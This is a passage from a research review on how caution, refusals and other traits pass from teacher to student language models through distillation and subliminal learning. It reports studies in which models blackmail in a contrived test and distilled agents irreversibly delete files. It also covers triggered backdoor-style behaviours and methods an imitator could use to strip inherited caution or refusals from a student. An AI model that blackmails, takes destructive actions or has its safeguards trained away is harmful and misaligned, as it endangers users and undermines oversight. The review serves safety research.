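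Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker throughout, and Granite showed none. The two Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen3 pair, so a lack of contrast can't explain the weak transfer. Family resemblance can't explain it either, because Ministral comes from the same company as its teacher and still picked up little. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise reports much weaker transfer of hidden traits between different models than within one model. A developer who can't choose which model an imitator trains therefore can't count on that model inheriting the teacher's caution by default.

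### What kind of caution it is

Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher also became more protective of furniture. Control pragmatism fell from 93.5% to 85.4% in Qwen2.5, from 97.8% to 92.7% in Ministral and from 94.7% to 81.7% in Granite. The students therefore partly inherited a general reluctance to accept losses. They still distinguished people from property, since Granite's harm avoidance rose by 27 points while its pragmatism fell by 13.

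ManagerBench scores also vary widely with the prompt and with whether the model reasons before answering. Before any distillation, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 17% of scenarios when it answered at once and in 35% when it reasoned first, while Granite fell from 33% to 24%. Simhi and colleagues measured 21% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 51% with Tang and Yen's prompt. They also found that adding one instruction stressing the goal lowered some models' harm avoidance by double digits. Comparisons between students under one prompt are therefore much more reliable than claims about how cautious a student is. Every scenario also forces a choice between two options, so a model that would ask a manager or look for a third option gets no credit for it.

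Tang and Yen's other behavioural test, PropensityBench, puts the students in a setting closer to that of real agents. A permitted tool keeps failing while pressure mounts, and a forbidden tool would work. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, Granite used it in 74.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 68.1% after learning from the harm-avoiding one, counting only scenarios in which it called some tool. Before distillation the figure was 71.5%. Copying the cautious teacher made Granite about three points safer on this test, compared with 27 on ManagerBench. Even that small difference depends on how one scores unfinished scenarios. If they all count as failures, the two Granite students are about equal under five of the six kinds of pressure.

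The Qwen2.5 results are even harder to interpret, because distillation cut the share of scenarios in which the model called a tool from 99% to between 4% and 37%, depending on the teacher. A student that rarely acts will rarely do harm, but that doesn't make it cautious in any useful sense.

### Refusals went their own way

On HarmBench, Qwen2.5 complied with 12.5% of harmful requests before distillation and 20.5% to 22.0% afterwards, with the version distilled from the harm-avoiding teacher complying slightly more often than the others. Granite's compliance fell from 10.5% to between 5.5% and 9.0%. Distillation therefore made Qwen2.5 refuse less and Granite refuse more, and the teacher's disposition had no consistent effect.

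The three Qwen3 teachers refused about equally often, so the students had no difference in refusals to inherit. The experiment shows that a teacher's caution about trade-offs doesn't affect how often its students refuse. It doesn't test whether refusals themselves can pass through ordinary answers. The Qwen2.5 student is a discouraging example of this, because it refused less after learning from a teacher that refused nearly everything on the list.

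Other experiments had similar results. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) trained students on number sequences written by a teacher that had been instructed to be evil. As the amount of data grew, the share of the students' open-ended answers that a judge model rated unsafe rose from 2.0% to 33.7%, but their chance of opening a reply to a harmful request with a word like "Sorry" hardly changed.

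*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) directly studies refusals, using teachers that refused almost every time a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teachers' full probabilities inherited more. Like the triggered refusals, ordinary refusals depend on a particular kind of prompt.

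### Attempts to block the transfer

If particular words carry the caution, removing them should stop students from picking it up. Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the positions where the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the word that appears and the opposite teacher would choose a different one. About 2% of positions qualified. Most were everyday words and punctuation, and none of the most frequent tokens were related to safety.

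They then retrained the students with those positions left out of the loss. The gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap for Qwen2.5 from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce the gap much for either model. Accuracy on new science questions barely changed. A small fraction of the text accounts for much of the difference in caution and little of the skill, which is evidence that the two can be separated. An outsider couldn't easily repeat this, though, because finding the positions requires access to both versions of the teacher.

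A possible limitation is that the teachers' short, intense training may have left traces of its own vocabulary in the science answers. The harm-accepting teacher diverges unusually often on "spread" and "round", and the harm-avoiding one on "hold", "outcome" and "alone". These five words, which are among those that most distinguish the teachers, all occur in the 22 pairs of endings that Tang and Yen used to create them. The careless endings include rounding a risk down and treating harm as lighter when it is spread thinly, and the cautious ones include holding a change. A model that learned caution through long, varied training might leave fainter or different traces.

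An outsider could easily try paraphrasing the answers. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model paraphrase all the answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. However, the paraphrasing was light. When Qwen2.5 paraphrased the answers, over 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the text.

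The student's caution also depended on which model rewrote the answers. When Ministral, the least cautious of the three, rewrote them, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance fell by 10 points even with the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, and by 27 with the harm-accepting teacher's. Qwen2.5's skill still rose by roughly 20 points when Ministral rewrote the original teacher's answers. An imitator who runs harvested text through a cheap, incautious model can thus end up with a student less cautious than it was at the start, even without knowing that the text carried any caution.

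Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's can also raise harm avoidance. Qwen2.5's harm avoidance rose from 31% to 39% when Tang and Yen replaced a quarter of the answers, and to 47% when they replaced half, about the same as with the original teacher alone.

A teacher can also influence a student without supplying any text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's own answers. With this method, harm avoidance in Qwen2.5 averaged 28.4% over three runs with the harm-accepting teacher, 35.5% with the original and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. In Granite it averaged 33.4%, 39.5% and 42.5%. The harm-accepting teacher accounts for most of these differences. The harm-avoiding teacher had no reliable advantage over the original in either student, perhaps because those two teachers were only six points apart.

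### What later training did

Tang and Yen then tried three kinds of safety training on the students of the original and harm-accepting teachers. Safety SFT used 5,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety data set. Generic DPO used 5,000 pairs on the same prompts, with the safer response marked as better. Targeted DPO used 5,000 new pairs in the style of ManagerBench. Half of these reward protecting people, and half reward sacrificing property for the goal.

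| Harm avoidance (%) | No further training | Safety SFT | Generic DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original teacher | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original teacher | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Safety SFT nearly eliminated harm avoidance, raised compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench to 60% or more, and lowered accuracy on science questions by 13 to 27 points. Training that does this much general damage isn't a fair test of whether a disposition lasts. Still, 5,000 examples erased more than the about 20 points of caution Granite had gained from its original teacher.

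Generic DPO improved caution and refusals together, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still trailed by 13 points in Qwen2.5 and 7 in Granite. Targeted DPO also raised harm avoidance but did not change compliance with harmful requests, which is another sign that one can train caution and refusals separately.

Tang and Yen left the harm-avoiding teacher's students out of this experiment. They were testing whether safety training can remove an inherited bad trait, so they didn't test whether an inherited good trait survives ordinary further training. A lasting difference between two students after safety training is encouraging evidence that inherited traits can persist, but it doesn't show how RL on coding tasks would affect a cautious student.

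### Traits that nobody planted

Tang and Yen used artificial teachers and small students. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), a post by Josh Engels from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, provides evidence from a commercial model. A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to SFT. The team investigated why deleting the SFT examples that display a bad trait often fails to remove it.

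The researchers studied three unwanted habits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it's wrong, it doubts that the year is 2026, and it blackmails someone in a contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was the answers already in that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

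The student doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely didn't when trained on Olmo's data, although the prompts were the same. Across the Gemini, Kimi and GLM teachers, students scored roughly in line with their teachers on both habits. Distress, however, dropped when the prompts changed, whichever teacher wrote the answers. So some traits come from the teacher, while others seem to depend more on what the prompts are about.

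The team then tried to remove the two habits the student had picked up from the teacher, doubting the date and blackmail. For the first, they picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for the second, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect. But when they kept the prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, the habit went away. When they used Gemini's answers for only those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, the student still picked up the habit.

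One explanation is that deleting examples leaves a gap, and the student fills it by generalising from the teacher's remaining answers. Replacement answers show it another way to behave. The team says it doesn't know which features of the remaining data lead the student to generalise this way.

Arthur Conmy repeated the experiment with openly available models and released the results as *hereditary weights*. His teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time. Training on 20,000 of its answers raised the blackmail rate of a student, Nvidia's Nemotron, from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, and having a better-behaved Qwen model answer them instead cut it to 9%. A smaller student, Qwen3.5-9B, hardly ever blackmailed after the same training.

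Conmy also studied Chinese political censorship, with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and the base version of the small Llama 3.2 as the student. Before training, the student denied about 1% of the documented facts in a set of sensitive questions. Afterwards it denied about 35%, even though Conmy had first removed the four answers out of 20,000 that a classifier flagged as sensitive. This seems to contradict CTGT's finding that GPT-OSS didn't pick up DeepSeek's censorship. The most likely reason is that GPT-OSS was already trained as an assistant, whereas Llama's base model had to learn to be one from Qwen's answers to all sorts of prompts, not only finance.

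These results are promising for a developer who wants caution to survive an imitator's filters. Even if the imitator deletes explicit signs of caution from the data, the student may still become cautious. But the imitator may be able to prevent this by replacing the answers to a few hundred well-chosen prompts. They would first have to find those prompts, and it isn't obvious in advance that role-play is what matters for blackmail.

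### Agents that learn to delete

Caution matters most when a model acts. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a student model picks up a teacher's habits of action from cleaned data. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 150 tasks where the correct action was to delete a file or close an account. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as listing records or writing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "remove" and "purge", and trained a second copy of Llama on the rest.

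The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a reversible action. It chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for unmodified Llama. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Some of this effect comes from the form of the teacher's plans rather than a learned preference for deletion. The plans were short and named a single action, and a student that learns to choose an action immediately will sometimes choose to delete. Dang and colleagues checked this with a control teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, with each deletion replaced by a reversible action. Its student still acted destructively in 6.9% of trials.

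A more realistic version of the test let the agents inspect their environment before acting and executed their tool calls. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for unmodified Llama. The habit transferred less strongly across model families. A Qwen2.5 student's rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three runs fell below the starting rate.

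Stricter cleaning didn't make the students safer. An AI auditor read all 1,200 plans from the three runs and found only one more to remove. Dang and colleagues suspect that the filtering itself may carry information about the teacher's bias. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the mix of tasks that remained depended on the bias even where no single plan revealed it. They couldn't establish this, and larger teachers passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of the data.

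When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students learned nothing of this conditional habit. The researchers caution that this teacher had learned its habit less thoroughly, but the failure matches the result for triggered refusals in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. It suggests that a cautious habit is most likely to transfer if the teacher shows it all the time.

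### Would it work for good traits?

Researchers worried that students might pick up a teacher's bad behaviour, so most of these experiments tested carelessness, blackmail, censorship and deletion. A developer who wants imitators to inherit caution needs the same process to work for good behaviour.

There is no obvious reason why caution shouldn't transfer, since the training loss doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones. The Qwen3 results fit this. The harm-avoiding teacher was less than 6 points more cautious than the original model, and its students were 7 to 13 points more cautious than the original model's students. The harm-accepting teacher was 26 points less cautious than the original model, and its students were 6 to 17 points less cautious than the original model's students. Relative to how much each teacher's caution had changed, caution transferred at least as well as carelessness.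 This is weak evidence, because harm avoidance shifted by 4 to 9 points between some runs that differed only in their random seed.

Dang and colleagues' control student is another example. Its teacher had learned always to prefer reversible actions. On 20 tasks that explicitly called for deletion, the student chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, against 1.0% for untouched Llama. Something like caution transferred very strongly, but the filter had removed only destructive plans, so the student may simply have copied the reversible actions it saw. The reversible action was also the wrong choice on these tasks. In one of them, policy required the removal of an account that belonged to a confirmed botnet, and an agent that won't remove it is unhelpful rather than safe.

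Google DeepMind's replacement experiment may be the most useful precedent, because a few hundred answers from better-behaved teachers removed blackmail from the student, in effect teaching it restraint. The team also notes that a behaviour is easier to pass to later models once a teacher has it, for instance from RL. Giving the teacher good traits is a separate line of work. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists a project at the same company that trains models on synthetic documents to instil positive principles.

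Even if training passes on good and bad traits equally, imitators select students by the tasks they finish, which favours careless ones. Imitators also mix answers from several teachers. Olmo's training answers came from two models, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of harvesting answers from several American ones. Nobody has measured how quickly a cautious teacher's influence fades in such a mixture. If it fades as quickly as the harm-accepting teacher's did, a developer whose model supplies half of an imitator's data may pass on very little caution.

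## What in the text carries a trait from teacher to student?

Tang and Yen's student models became more or less cautious after training on correct science answers that never mention safety. The teachers' wording must have differed in some way. The difference could be a hidden signal, a statistical pattern that affects a student only if its weights are nearly the same as the teacher's. It could also be a faint but meaningful signal, such as a slight preference for careful words, which would affect almost any model in the same way. Outsiders usually train a model whose weights differ from those of the model they copy, so a developer who wants copies to inherit caution needs to know which kind of signal transmits it.

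### Owls and number sequences

The best-known hidden signal comes from *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write number sequences. After discarding every output that broke a strict number format, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* that this student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

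This transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues also found it with preferences for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A teacher that gave broadly harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither AI classifiers nor the researchers reading the data could reliably find the trait in it.

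Transfer depended on which model the student started from. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier weights. If the numbers had a general meaning related to owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too.

The method doesn't work for every trait. Cloud and colleagues say in the discussion under their post that they couldn't transmit wealth-seeking. In the same discussion, a reader who repeated the owl experiment reported that the student also said "owl" more often when asked for its *least* favourite animal (about 1% of the time, up from almost never before training) or for any three-letter word. Part of the apparent preference for owls may therefore be a greater tendency to say the word. Tang and Yen's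 measure of caution doesn't have this problem, because it counts choices between two courses of action.

### Why imitating one thing changes another

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the teacher's original weights. The theorem is easiest to follow when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step that lowers some loss $L_T$, such as the loss on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". The step changes the shared starting weights by $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.

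The student starts from the original weights and takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on that input. With learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. Since $\Delta_T$ was the direction that lowered $L_T$, the student's loss on the owl sentence falls or stays the same, even if the input was a list of numbers.

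For example, an invented model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero. Its output is $a+b$ on animal questions and $a$ on number questions. Owl training raises both of the teacher's weights to 0.1, so its animal output becomes 0.2 and its number output 0.1. A student that trains only to match the number output raises $a$ to 0.1. Its animal output also rises to 0.1, half the teacher's change, although it never saw an animal question. A student from another model family might have a number output of $-a$. It would lower $a$ to match the teacher, and its animal output would fall.

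The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. Cloud and colleagues note that it assumes single small training steps, a student that sees the teacher's scores for every token, and unfiltered outputs. An imitator who trains for thousands of steps on selected text meets none of these conditions. The theorem also allows the student's movement toward the teacher to be negligible, and Cloud and colleagues say they wouldn't have predicted their results from it. It is still useful because it rules out movement away from the teacher when the two models share starting weights.

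*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds experimental support. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student barely changed the model's preferences but made transfer considerably stronger. Random noise creates accidental links between unrelated outputs, like the shared weight $a$ in the example, and the two models have the same links because they received the same noise.

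### Where the signal is in the text

Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal at individual positions in the number sequences. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write the same next token, so that token can't steer a student toward one animal over the other. At the few remaining positions, the teachers would write different tokens, called divergence tokens. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these positions out of the student's loss mostly removed the transfer.

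In Tang and Yen's science answers, the same treatment narrowed the gap in caution without closing it, so other features of prose seem to carry the trait too. Banning a fixed list of words would narrow the gap less, because the same word can be a divergence token in one place and not in another. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences.

Sometimes much of the signal is in how often each number appears, rather than in a few critical positions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026; a different Tang) counted how often a biased teacher began its sequences with each number. They then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. In small Pythia models, students trained on the artificial sequences still acquired 40% to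 92% of the preference that the real sequences produced. The range was 5% to 36% in OLMo models, and in earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so which part of the text carries the signal evidently varies from model to model.

### A single direction inside the model

Finding the important tokens doesn't explain how training on them makes the student prefer owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the teacher's instruction acts like adding one fixed direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add nearly the same direction without the instruction.

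The teacher's direction was the average difference in its activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats". The student's direction was the average change in its activations after fine-tuning. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, the two directions became closely aligned. When a student trained on neutral numbers instead, the similarity between its direction and the teacher's stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means identical.

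Alignment alone could be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both models. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers learned almost nothing of the trait. When they added the direction to the teacher in place of the instruction, students did learn it. Undoing the student's shift along its own direction removed more than half of the trait, and adding that direction to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the trait. A large part of the effect therefore depends on one direction, though they don't claim that all of it does.

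This also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. Of 16 animals, students mostly learned to favour those for which steering could change the original model's answers. Steering never made Qwen2.5 favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and its students didn't learn to favour them from numbers either. Students also learned random directions from a steered teacher's text, but these had no recognisable effect on behaviour. If this explanation is right, a developer who wants students to inherit caution would need a form of caution that the student's starting model already represents well.

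Blank and colleagues also report that the effect needs a particular kind of optimiser and fails when all the weights are trained instead of a small add-on. Tang, Anand and Paulo got transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent on all the weights, so neither condition is a general rule, though their models were far smaller. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also found that the effect in Qwen weakened or disappeared when the standing instruction at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. An imitator who gives the student a new name and instruction might therefore remove a hidden trait unintentionally.

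### Many faint correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account that doesn't need a shared starting model. It rests on an approximation:

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\ \approx\ \langle \phi(s),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

Here $s$ is a standing instruction, $p$ a user's prompt and $r$ a response. The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn texts into lists of roughly 10,000 numbers, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The formula fits real models fairly well.

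An instruction such as "avoid harm even at a cost" then corresponds to a direction, $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for no instruction. If the instruction makes a response more likely, $\langle v,\psi(p,r)\rangle$ is positive and the response leans toward caution, whatever its topic. Responses that a model writes under the instruction lean this way on average because the instruction influenced which ones it wrote. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains the last step. Fine-tuning on many responses moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's uninstructed state, toward the sum of their $\psi$ vectors. If that sum leans toward caution, the student starts to act as if it had received the instruction.

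The leaning of any one response can be tiny. Suppose it averages 0.02, with random scatter of about 1 from response to response. Over 100 responses, the leanings add up to 2, much less than the scatter's total of about 10. Over 10,000 responses, the leanings add up to 200, twice the scatter's total of about 100. This fits the observation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

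*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measured the accumulation directly. A single example's leaning only weakly predicted the immediate change in the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Across ten students trained on groups of examples sorted by leaning, the correlation between leaning and the change after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over groups raises correlations anyway, but we would also expect this pattern if small effects add up.

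Aden-Ali and colleagues tested their account without any trait-bearing writer. They started from ordinary preference data and scored each pair, a better response $r^+$ and a worse one $r^-$, by how much an instruction would widen a model's preference for the better one:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\Pr[r^+\mid p,s]}{\Pr[r^-\mid p,s]}-\log\frac{\Pr[r^+\mid p]}{\Pr[r^-\mid p]}$$

The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs, filtered out those related to the target behaviour, and trained students on the rest without the instruction. Some students answered in Spanish after training only on English text, and others took on the persona of an evil ruler. The same selected data worked on models from different families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method for sycophancy and misalignment. Both were higher in every student model than in the same model trained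 on a random subset of the data.

Syla and Li attribute this to $\psi$ being roughly the same in different models, so a response that leans toward Spanish in one model also does in another. A company that sells access to a model can't use the method as it stands. Customers who copy the model collect only single answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on such data because it is less varied. The company also has to answer whatever customers ask. It could write several good answers to each question and return the one that leans most toward caution, but none of these experiments tried that.

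### Faithful paraphrases

Imitators mostly collect prose, so number sequences are a poor model of their data. Gisler and colleagues kept the meaning of the text fixed and let the teacher control only the wording. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An AI judge threw out any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained a student from the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

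Preference for dolphins rose by 19 points relative to a student trained on neutral paraphrases, and preference for eagles rose by 11. Preference for elephants and wolves rose by only two or three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The teacher was instructed to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, so an unprompted habit may transfer less strongly.

The researchers also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Its student still liked dolphins 18 points more than the control student did. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the rise. A second AI judge and manual checks found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only about 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases.

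So a developer's model can give customers exactly the content they wanted and still influence a student through its phrasing. But Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student throughout, so the phrasing may have influenced the student only because the weights matched. Their paraphrases also came from the teacher that had the trait. An imitator would paraphrase with a different model, which in *Imprinting* added that model's own influence.

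### How much of a change gets through

Animal preferences provide little evidence of how much safety a student might gain or lose. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this for refusals. They weakened the refusals of two teachers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, by steering them at several strengths against the direction associated with refusing. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students from the same model family trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

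They then sent every model 100 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with. The transfer ratio compares the student's change with the teacher's:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{student of steered teacher}-\text{control student}}{\text{steered teacher}-\text{original teacher}}$$

At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher's compliance rose from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60% of the requests and the control student with 6%, so

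$$\tau=\frac{60-6}{92-4}=\frac{54}{88}\approx 0.61$$

The student therefore picked up about three-fifths of the teacher's change from answers to harmless prompts.

| Steering against refusal | Qwen2.5 teacher (%) | Qwen2.5 student (%) | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher (%) | Llama-2 student (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
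| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Llama-2 behaved differently. The student's compliance hardly changed as the teacher's rose to 45%, then jumped to 25% when the teacher's reached 94%. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's own safety training resists the signal up to a threshold. A transfer ratio measured once therefore can't be applied to other models, or even to other settings of the same model.

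The figures are also rough. The Qwen2.5 student's 60% is based on 100 test requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. That alone puts the ratio anywhere from 0.50 to 0.72. In the harmful-request test, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were garbled at the strongest setting.

It is also unclear how hidden the signal was. The prompts were harmless, but the researchers filtered the answers only for repetition and failed generations. A teacher steered away from refusing may write with fewer warnings or a more eager tone, and a student could learn from those visible differences. The researchers also didn't steer a teacher in a random direction for comparison, so some of the change may come from training on text from a model steered in any direction.

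Even so, the experiment fills a gap that *Imprinting* left, because these teachers differed in how often they refused, and training on their ordinary answers changed how often their students refused. But the students started out with refusal behaviour and lost it. Konig and colleagues didn't steer a teacher toward refusing more or train a student that had no safeguards to begin with. A developer would need evidence on both, and on students from other model families.

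### Why some traits cross between model families

Granite and Ministral picked up caution from Qwen3, which is puzzling if hidden signals need shared weights. Hidden transfer between different models does exist, but it is weak. Tang, Anand and Paulo varied the starting weights, the training data and the architecture separately, and found transfer through number sequences in every case. A training run counts as showing an effect here only if the student beat every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs showed an effect, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the probability of the target animal. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs did, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

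*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* selected training data to make cross-family transfer more likely. The student's own model ranked 40,000 number sequences by how strongly they leaned toward the trait, and the student trained on the top 10,000. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45% of the time after learning from a malicious Qwen teacher, but less than 0.5% of the time after learning from a malicious Llama or Gemma teacher. The students had learned the numbers well. In the parallel owl experiments, some students first moved toward the trait and then drifted back as training continued.

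*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports a different result for prose, where normal-looking text passed a favourable view of Catholicism, New York City or Stalin from one model family to another. Gisler and colleagues note that this text still contained associations with the target after filtering, which would mean that the text's meaning carried the signal, though faintly.

Blank and colleagues' account can explain both kinds of result. Adding a direction to a model's activations has some effects that make sense in any model, such as a warmer tone, and others that are specific to that model's weights. Filtering the data to numbers leaves only the model-specific effects, so only a model closely related to the teacher can learn from them. Prose keeps some of the meaningful effects, which a model from another family can learn. However, one of their tests doesn't quite fit this account. Steering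 OLMo with its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as expected, but no better at predicting Qwen's prose about the trait.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues separates the two signals more cleanly. The students generated their own text, and a teacher with a preference for bears scored the most likely next tokens. When the researchers removed animal names from the scoring, some transfer survived between copies of the same model, but almost none survived from a small Pythia teacher to a larger Pythia student. Nearly all the transfer between the different-sized models came through the animal names, which have the same meaning in both.

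The caution in *Imprinting* is therefore more likely to be carried faintly by the meaning of the text than by a hidden signal. That would also fit the differences between students, since models may represent words such as "hold" and "outcome" differently. Nobody has confirmed this by checking whether the divergence tokens that affect Granite have meanings related to risk.

### Planting caution on purpose

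A developer could rely on a hidden signal only when the student starts from the developer's own weights. That covers a company distilling its own models, and people who fine-tune an open model on text from a more cautious version of it. The signal's advantage in those cases is that reading or filtering the text won't reliably remove it. An outsider copying a closed model avoids the signal by starting from a different model, as most would do anyway.

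Faint but meaningful signals can reach those outsiders, but an imitator also has better ways to find them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a tool that searches for the instruction that best explains a data set. It identified planted traits in selected preference data and almost always returned generic instructions for random data. An imitator who used it to discover that harvested answers lean toward caution could then train against that tendency. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* adds a penalty that keeps a student from moving along a chosen trait direction. In Qwen, this cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The penalty works only against a trait the imitator has already identified, and someone indifferent to safety has little reason to look for one.

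It is also difficult to transmit only the intended trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each of several categories. Related preferences rose along with the intended one, often by more. Something similar may have happened in *Imprinting*, where students of the cautious teacher also became more protective of furniture. A developer who tries to transmit a reluctance to injure people may get a student that is reluctant to act at all, and other developers would soon train that reluctance away.

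A teacher's own behaviour doesn't reliably predict what its students will inherit. Tang, Anand and Paulo gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on synthetic documents, then varied only how the documents expressed it. When statements of the preference came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. The experiments used small models and on-policy distillation, which outsiders can seldom use. But if caution works the same way, two teachers with equal scores on ManagerBench could have very different effects on their students, and the developer would find out only by training and testing students from several model families.

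## Why are refusals easier to lose than skills?

Refusals are easier to lose than skills for two reasons. Safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a model's answer, so a small amount of further training can undo it. And when someone trains a student model to imitate another model, the answers they want to keep demonstrate skills but contain no refusals, so nothing in that training preserves the student's own refusals.

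### Safety in the first few words

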